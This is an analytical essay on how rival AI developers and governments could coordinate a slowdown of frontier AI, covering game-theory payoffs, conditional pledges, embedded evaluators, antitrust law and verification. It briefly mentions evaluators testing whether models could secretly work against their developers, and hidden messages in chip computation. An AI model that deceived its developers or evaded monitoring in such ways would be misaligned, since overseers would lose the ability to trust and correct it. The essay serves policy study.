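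The money at stake is weaker evidence than it seems that developers would be tempted to race while others held back. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. A developer that held back alone could lose its share to rivals, who would gain the customers it lost, so a larger market increases both the fear of being left behind and the temptation to race. But a developer would benefit from racing while others held back only if this left it better off than a joint slowdown, after allowing for the danger, and revenue figures can't show that.

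Companies' political choices are also hard to interpret. Sinha reports that calls to President Trump from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company SpaceXAI killed a proposed self-regulatory body in August 2026. They argued that it would entrench the three leading labs. In September Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. He may have wanted a slowdown but disliked the proposed body, or he may have seen no downside in endorsing a plan that named no rate of progress. Sinha favours the second explanation for the chief executives who endorsed the plan that weekend.

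The evidence of temptation is somewhat stronger for governments. Sinha quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Bessent was expressing a fear of losing. Trump could have meant either that losing would be a disaster or that winning would be worth almost any risk. Roussel and colleagues offer some contrary evidence, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But signing a declaration is easy, and it doesn't show what a government would do if its rivals stopped.

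A guarantee therefore looks more promising for companies whose leaders take the danger seriously than for governments that see AI as a contest for world leadership. Even among companies, relying on a guarantee without some penalty for racing would be risky. If a developer thought to be racing only for fear that its rivals would race was in fact tempted by the chance to get ahead, it would race anyway, while the developer that held back was paid and no longer competing with it.

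### When one side doubts the danger

Sinha reports that Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". A government or company that agrees with him can disagree with its rivals about almost every payoff in the game. The table uses the LessWrong post's model, in which winning is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9.

| | Danger of 1% | Danger of 20% |
|---|---|---|
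| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Race against a restrainer | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.09 | −1.80 |
| Restrain alone | −1.08 | −2.60 |

Suppose a developer that puts the danger at 1% faces one that puts it at 20%. The doubter races whatever its rival does. The worried developer can foresee this, so it races too, because racing gives it −1.80 and restraining alone gives it −2.60. A guarantee of just over 0.80 would persuade it to restrain, but the doubter would still race and the guarantor would have to pay out. Offering the doubter the same guarantee would achieve nothing, because the worried developer is already restraining and the doubter still gains 0.90 by racing.

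Some doubters may not want joint restraint. If they think that AI will create new wealth as well as shift power, they may prefer both sides to race, which game theorists call deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind. In each round, two players who both chose unsafe development earned 2 each, while two who both chose safe development earned 1 each. Over the whole game, always choosing safe development was worth 59 on average, and always choosing unsafe development was worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety was therefore better only if the risk of disaster was above about 13%. A player who thought the risk was 5% would have preferred both sides to race, so a guarantee would have had no problem to solve.

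In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, both sides hold the same view of the danger, so this disagreement doesn't arise. Roussel and colleagues suggest studying different beliefs in later work. Better evidence could bring the two sides closer to agreeing that the danger is high, or that it is low. A charge on racing could influence a doubter without changing its mind. But in the example, where winning the race is worth 1, the charge would have to exceed 0.90, so the authority would have to take nearly the whole prize.

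## What conditional pledges to slow AI exist?

AI developers have so far made statements about restraint but have not given one another guarantees. Few of these statements are conditional pledges, meaning public promises, legally binding or not, to hold back if named others do the same. Some are promises that depend on a different condition, such as the size of a company's lead. Others are proposals that still need signers, or endorsements of a joint slowdown by people who have made no promises themselves.

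| | Who would act | Trigger | What they would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy (2026) | Anthropic | Serious risk while it has a significant lead | Delay development | Company promise |
| OpenAI's safety framework (2025) | OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own safeguards | Reserved right |
| Evaluator pledges (September 2026) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None for Anthropic; Anthropic's move for OpenAI | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Promises, partly kept |
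| Anthropic's terms for a pause (June 2026) | Leading companies in several countries | All agree to stop on the same terms | Pause | Endorsement |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter (July 2026) | Governments | None | Help develop tools for slowing automated AI research | Request |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Developers that join | A model fails a safety test | Pause related work | Proposal |
| Researchers' pledge (May 2026) | Individual researchers | Enough pledges at each laboratory | Stop capability work for some months | Proposal |
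| Scott Alexander's fallback (autumn 2026) | The most safety-minded leading companies | AI is about to become dangerously powerful | Pause together | Proposal |

### Promises in company policies

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, dropped that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The critic Nathan Calvin later listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, including the delay to Mythos.

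Under the new policy, whether Anthropic holds back depends on how far ahead it is. A leader has time to pause, but pausing alone is riskiest for a developer when the race is close, and in a close race rivals can no longer expect Anthropic to stop. If two evenly matched companies adopted the same rule, neither would pause, even if both preferred to pause together. Each would need to add a clause saying that it will also pause if the other does.

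OpenAI's policy includes a condition based on its rivals' actions, but that condition allows the company to be less cautious. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need, and reserved the right to relax those safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Rodriguez still treated the clause as one of OpenAI's rules on 1 December 2026, so it probably remains in force.

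A threat to respond in kind can discourage cheating if the response hurts the cheat. Here the response would increase the danger for everybody, and a company that doubts the danger would hardly be put off by it. One careless rival is also enough to set off the clause. If each of five rivals had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of them did. (OpenAI's 2018 charter points the other way, with a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead.)

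### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic set out the terms on which it would favour a pause, having just warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might be able to design their own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions (Fortune 2026). Somebody would also have to decide what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that a single company could pause more easily but thought that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

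Those terms could become an assurance contract if they included names, a number and a date. For now, a rival can't tell whether its signature would count towards the total, or whether Anthropic would stop if OpenAI and Google agreed but no Chinese company did.

Hassabis's "I think so" is even looser. According to Shapira in *Special Report*, the interviewer asked only whether Hassabis would *advocate* for a pause if every country also paused. After saying "I think so", he spoke of "a slightly slower pace" and said that coordination was hard. Advocating a pause falls short of promising to join one, and no company could ever show that every country had stopped. Shapira added that it was unclear whether Hassabis was speaking for Google DeepMind, because one of its policy leads had since responded to talk of a coordinated slowdown with a mocking meme.

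The letter *Pacing the Frontier* was published in July 2026. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees signed it, from every American frontier company. The signers wanted the government to support international work on the technical tools and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, but neither the letter nor those messages oblige a signer to stop work or a company to slow down. Fist and Khan read the letter as a request for the *option* of slowing down. They support preparing that option, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

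Such tools would matter to any later pledge, because its trigger has to be measurable. Mowshowitz reported in early December that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and had since suggested using the figure to track progress and help pace it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. Developers could agree to limit how fast it falls. However, base models have not yet gone through later rounds of training, and a company might still make large gains in those.

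Amodei's two essays contain a few things that Anthropic does alone and a much longer list of things that he wants everyone to do. In September Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He expected some kinds of coordination between companies to need government support because of legal obstacles. The second essay, at the end of November, turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) lists his five proposals:

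- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access
- a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model can help build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

A law along these lines would have the same effect as a contract that every company in the country had signed, so no American developer would have to trust another to sign. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar think it is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright.

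Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but only of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen it over time and has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei would require of everyone. The gap roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic would accept jointly than alone, although it may also reflect doubts about how well a longer wait would work. A promise to move to 60 days once OpenAI and Google had done so would be a true conditional pledge, and a fairly easy one to make.

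Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends only on Anthropic's own judgement, not on what rivals do. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thought the company would recognise when to stop and then do so. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. A yes would mean that Amodei sees a full stop as an assurance game, while a no would mean that reassurance about rivals could lead Anthropic to slow down but never to stop.

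### Matching a rival on evaluators

One small promise has already led a rival to make a similar one. After Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and made no commitment for his company, xAI.

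Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. Both work with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, plus SecureBio and Faculty at an early stage | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Each assessor gets the models, code, data and conversations that its task calls for |
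| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; free conversation only with pre-approved staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms are close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic then became more open during negotiations. METR may publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. SecureBio, which reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological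 weapons, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish.

Under agreements with OpenAI, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. But if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

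Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She asked listeners to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company business only with approved colleagues. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

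In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which OpenAI had accepted independent assessments, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He later wrote that neither company had given evaluators the full access that the phrase suggests.

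Encouragingly, it took little to get a matching promise in this episode. Anthropic acted first, and its main rival, OpenAI, felt some pressure to follow. But nobody had defined "employee-like access" beforehand, so OpenAI could deliver something narrower without clearly breaking its promise. Letting evaluators in also exposes trade secrets and annoys people, but it doesn't set a company back by months. A promise to match a rival's slowdown would be far harder to keep, and a word like "pause" is at least as open to interpretation.

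### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and treat a failed test as the trigger for a pause. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers, once told, pause related work. They then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

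The scheme tackles a problem that a company's own policy can't solve. If a developer promises to pause when its model fails a test, reporting a failure means stopping alone, which gives it a reason to test gently or argue with the result. If its rivals have to stop as well, it loses less by reporting the failure. But a company that had fallen behind might be glad to report a failure, because the leaders would have to stop too.

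Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a plan for AI developers to pause. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, so one that pauses still has to hope that others will. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but think that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would be a serious obstacle.

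METR's presence inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is a step towards the third version. The companies would still need to agree that a bad result at either would stop work at both.

### A pledge for researchers

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers rather than companies would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months once enough researchers at each of the frontier laboratories had made the same pledge. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or go to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. An anonymous survey would first find out what conditions researchers might accept. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

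This pledge is an ordinary assurance contract, so signatories get no bonus if it fails. A researcher who thinks that quitting alone would change nothing can sign without having to do so. But a shortfall at any one laboratory blocks the whole pledge. If each of the seven laboratories had an independent 80% chance of reaching its threshold, the chance of all seven succeeding would be only about 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese laboratories would raise that to 33%, but it might also put off Western researchers who worry about Chinese competition.

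A website would publish how many people had pledged at each laboratory without naming the laboratories, for example 27 at one and 98 at another. Pledgers could see the trigger approaching and prepare for it. Letting people see earlier choices greatly improved the success rate in Erev and Rapoport's experiment, so the tallies might also help recruitment. Hiding the names protects people at a laboratory with few signers, but it also hides which laboratory is delaying the trigger.

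The practical obstacles are serious. The site would have to check that a pledger works at a frontier laboratory without exposing them to their employer, and any way of confirming a work email address carries some risk. People who change jobs would need to withdraw their pledges, or the tally would include researchers who could no longer walk out. Employers could also dismiss researchers who walked out. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. If *K* were three, those 60 days could end before the pause did. Chinese researchers might face consequences from their government as well as their employer.

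A fund to replace lost pay would be a small-scale guarantee, and might persuade people who can't afford a few months without a salary. It wouldn't solve the visa problem, or make a walkout succeed if companies could carry on without the people who left. Companies are more likely to manage that as AI systems take over more of the research, so such a pledge may become less effective the longer it takes to organise.

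### Stop now or wait for the others?

In the autumn of 2026 a long argument began over whether worried companies and employees should stop working on AI without waiting for others. Alexander's *Against SURA* named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he defined it, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their employees should quit, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others don't. He complained that its supporters had no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

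According to Mowshowitz, Alexander worries that a global pause, his Plan A, will probably fail and that calls for unilateral restraint would damage the fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the most safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, they agree to pause among themselves and put everything into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. If the careful people had already quit, the careless companies would be ahead at the critical moment, and a pause among the careful ones would achieve little.

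The fallback contains a conditional pledge to pause, but the companies would have to agree that the critical point had arrived just when a short lead might be worth most and the temptation to break the agreement would be greatest. The pause could last only as long as their lead over everyone outside the agreement. Oliver Habryka, arguing with Alexander in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people intend) within a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander put the chance of success at 90% or more if the plan were carried out really well, though he didn't expect it to go that well.

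Mowshowitz accepted what he called Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is unlikely and much of the hope for a good outcome lies in the fallback. He also agreed that the fallback would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped. But he denied that this settles what any particular person should do. A few resignations with public warnings could raise alarm without emptying the careful companies, and he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance.

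Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the reasoning behind Plan C. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and thinks the plan fails this test. In practice, he argued, it amounts to the same thing as cruder calls to build powerful AI first because it is dangerous and we are the good guys. This is a problem for a joint pause too. Every company can consider itself careful, and if each speeds up to gain a lead over the others, the plan causes the race it was meant to manage.

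*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had repeatedly said his first choice was a mutual pause including governments, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He also accepted that the companies might fail to agree. By then the two sides hoped for fairly similar things, but they still disagreed about what a company should do while nobody else has stopped.

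Irving proposes that a company pause and then end the pause if nobody follows. The pause could cover only frontier training runs, or smaller capability experiments too. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their own teams and projects.

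### Is a conditional promise easier to get?

Intuitively, a company should agree more readily to stop *if others do* than to stop regardless, which supports Alexander's side of the argument. Irving objected that the evidence about rivals is ambiguous, and the two-developer game can test how much this ambiguity matters.

Suppose a developer promises to restrain if the evidence indicates that its rival is restraining, and otherwise races. The evidence is wrong with probability *q*, whichever choice the rival has made. If the rival restrains, the developer gets 10 when the evidence is right and 7 when it is wrong. If the rival races, it gets 4 or 0. With *p* as the chance that the rival restrains, keeping such a promise is at least as good as racing when

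(10 − 3*q*)*p* + 4(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) ≥ 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 4*q*/(3 + *q*).

| Chance that the evidence is wrong | Lowest chance of the rival's restraint at which the promise beats racing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% |

In this game, an unconditional pause makes sense only if a developer gives its rival at least a 57% chance of restraint. The conditional promise requires less trust whenever the evidence is better than chance, which supports the intuition that it is easier to make. But when the evidence is wrong 20% of the time, a developer that gives its rival more than about an 84% chance of restraint does better to pause unconditionally, because it would lose more by acting on a false alarm than it would gain from the condition's protection. Irving is therefore right that the conditional promise is not *strictly* easier,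 though with these numbers the exception applies mainly to developers that hardly need reassurance.

His pause looks better when its limited length is taken into account. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 4 from racing. If one tries a short pause, it gets 3 if its rival keeps racing, and both get 10 if the rival follows. The trial is worth making if the chance that the rival follows is at least one in seven. If the pause were so long that failure left the developer with nothing, that chance would have to be at least 40%.

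The calculation above holds *p* fixed, but a visible pause can change what the rival does. In the assurance game, a rival that sees a real pause gets 10 by joining it and 7 by racing on, so it should join. The developer's main risk is then that its rival has different payoffs and is tempted to get ahead. Two conditional promises can fail even without that temptation. If each company promises to stop once the other *has stopped*, both can race on forever without breaking their word. An assurance contract avoids this because it takes effect when the companies sign, and both then stop on the same date.

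Companies' behaviour in 2026 gives Irving some support, because they did act on evidence about their own systems. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, as Rodriguez recounts, and Anthropic put off its next training run without waiting for anyone. None of the company commitments in the table obliges a developer to slow down because a named rival has. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic had already given up its broader promise to stop alone, which suggests that a long unconditional pause is also very hard to get.

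Irving's plan also faces the problem of ambiguous evidence, because the company that pauses first must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. If each company defines its own pause, one may stop all its capability research while another stops only its largest training run, and the first must judge whether that counts. A mistake here adds some weeks of delay, which is better than discovering that a supposedly binding deal binds no one. The company could limit the delay further by announcing at the start which rivals it is waiting for, what they would have to stop, and the date it will resume if they haven't.

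## Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down, and can anyone check?

A company can lawfully pause its own training and announce when it will resume, but signing a contract with its rivals to pause together may break American antitrust law. Even a lawful contract would do little to reassure the signers unless each could check that the others had stopped.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts review most agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning automatically, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

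A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the legal researcher Felstead assessed the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High | It resembles a limit on output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se |
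| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | In between | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires pauses | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Antitrust law favours voluntary pausing, which does the least to reassure a developer about its rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. An assurance contract between developers would have most of these features.

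A developer could lose under the rule of reason too. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by safety tests, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the companies. Courts have also made exceptions for industries that can't offer a product unless competitors agree on some limits, as sports teams must agree on rules.

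A company's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win in court. The government can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who can claim three times their losses. In the two-developer game, joint restraint is worth 6 more to each side than joint racing, so an expected legal cost above 6 would stop them from signing.

### Parallel pledges

Developers could instead make separate public pledges. Courts have held that competitors don't break Section 1 merely by watching and copying one another, so OpenAI took little antitrust risk when it matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. But a court could infer an unwritten agreement if companies negotiated in private and then published pledges with the same dates and conditions.

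The content of the pledges also matters. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with joint safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. A court would look much more favourably on the joint research.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to help it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, which could turn the pledge into an agreement. Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise to help could raise antitrust problems.

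A guarantee may be legally safer than an assurance contract, because each developer would deal only with the guarantor and make no promises to its rivals. But it would still resemble the shared auditor in the table, since separate contracts could together slow the whole industry.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote to his first essay, as quoted by Holland & Knight. Altman replied that companies didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

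Both sides may be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Lehane's talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broad agreement to slow down. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the same distinction. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without causing concern, and warnings about dangerous AI models are similar. An agreement on the pace of development or the timing of releases is much closer to what the law forbids.

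Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies would set the rules for everyone. His worry applies especially to a slowdown, which could protect the leaders' position if smaller rivals had to slow down too.

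Some companies evidently still want more protection. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

### Has the law changed?

Congress had not passed a waiver by the end of November. The closest thing to one is a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating on 1 December. The senators' bill would make it safer for a developer to warn its rivals about a failed test, but as reported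 it would not let them all agree to stop.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending an existing law on joint research as a more direct remedy. The law keeps qualifying projects from being automatically illegal and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception to that exclusion for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

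The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish new guidelines. They withdrew their old ones in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had issued nothing by August, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The old guidelines would have been little help to the leading developers, because the main safe zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Guidelines can't stop private lawsuits, either. In the meantime, companies can request a business review, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a particular plan.

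A legal duty to pause would remove the problem. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would go part of the way. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). One of its two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

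### What could a trigger measure?

Suppose the legal problem were solved. Signers and guarantors would still need something to measure, and there are four obvious candidates.

| Measure | Main advantage | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model | Large training runs are hard to hide | A developer can improve its models in other ways |
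| Embedded evaluators' reports | Evaluators can see unreleased models and plans | The company controls what they see |
| Model releases | Everyone can see them | A developer can race without releasing anything |
| Tests of capability | They measure the danger more directly | Experts disagree about how to measure it, and nobody can test a secret model |

Training compute is probably the best starting point. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. But Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a shift in computing power from training to inference (running a finished model). Developers can use inference to get better answers from a model or to help train its successor, so a limit on training alone could miss some of the progress.

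Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three methods, at least one of which would have to work. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

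If states didn't trust such checks, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this a last resort because it would also end the income from existing models. That loss could turn the two-developer assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if it cut the payoff from joint restraint from 10 to 6, a developer could get 7 by racing while the other held back.

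A rule about how companies use their chips might cost less. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to devote all their computing power to running models for customers. They would keep their income but have no capacity left for training.

Model releases don't reliably show whether a company is racing. Anthropic held Mythos back for months while it stayed in the lead, and a company that had stopped training could still release a model it had finished earlier. Measures of capability are better in principle, but on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. According to *AI breakout time*, existing models speed up work on their successors, so a company that cheated would get from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability faster than it got from 60% to 80%. A pledge that takes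 effect only when models are already close to dangerous will therefore leave its signers little time to react to cheating.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI is limited, and the companies could end it. The most workable trigger for a payout may be a large training run that evaluators have confirmed, because evidence of the run and the evaluators' findings could be checked against each other.

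Imperfect evidence makes a guarantee weaker and more expensive. In the two-developer game, a guarantee of 5 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. But if the guarantor notices secret racing only half the time, a lone restrainer can expect 2.5, and its critical belief rises from zero to 33%. The guarantor would then have to promise more than 8 to make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If the evidence wrongly shows racing 10% of the time, a guarantor that promised 5 also pays each developer 0.5 on average when both keep their word.

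### The RAND model

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, uses a two-stage model to examine what two rival states would need to sustain restraint if neither could directly see whether the other was complying.

In the first stage, each state chooses how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. In the second, the states deal with each other repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

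Domestic oversight comes first because a government can't prove to a rival that its companies have stopped if it doesn't know what they are doing. Sytsma and Moon recommend registers of computing power, licences, inspections of data centres and compulsory incident reports. A domestic law could both make a pause lawful for the companies and produce evidence for other countries.

But a state may not want to open up its industry unless it expects its rival to do the same. If either doubts the other, they may both stay opaque and race, even though both would prefer restraint. This is much like an assurance game in which the states choose whether to be transparent. The state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible, so RAND suggests that its rival consider reducing that burden through technical help or shared monitoring systems. Inspection methods that keep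 sensitive information secret would also reduce it.

In the second stage, a state complies if it would lose more from being caught than it could gain by cheating. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time is left to carry it out. The game with temptation illustrates this (the numbers are not RAND's). Each quarter, joint restraint gives each side 10, joint racing gives each side 4, and a secret racer gets 12 while the other holds back. If either side catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A side that cheats for one quarter therefore gains 2, but loses 6 in every remaining quarter if the other side notices.

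| Chance that AGI arrives in any quarter | Average number of quarters left after this one | Chance of being caught needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2% |
| 25% | 3 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 75% | ⅓ | 100% |

Even poor monitoring is enough when AGI is a distant prospect, but perfect monitoring may not be enough when AGI seems imminent. The table is optimistic because it leaves out the chance that a state reaches AGI first by cheating.

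Fear of a catastrophe helps deter cheating, since a cheat would suffer from the catastrophe too. If that fear reduced the gain from cheating by 1, it would halve all the percentages in the last column. Sytsma and Moon find that this fear deters some cheating, but that only a real chance of being caught will deter states that cheat mainly to reach AGI first.

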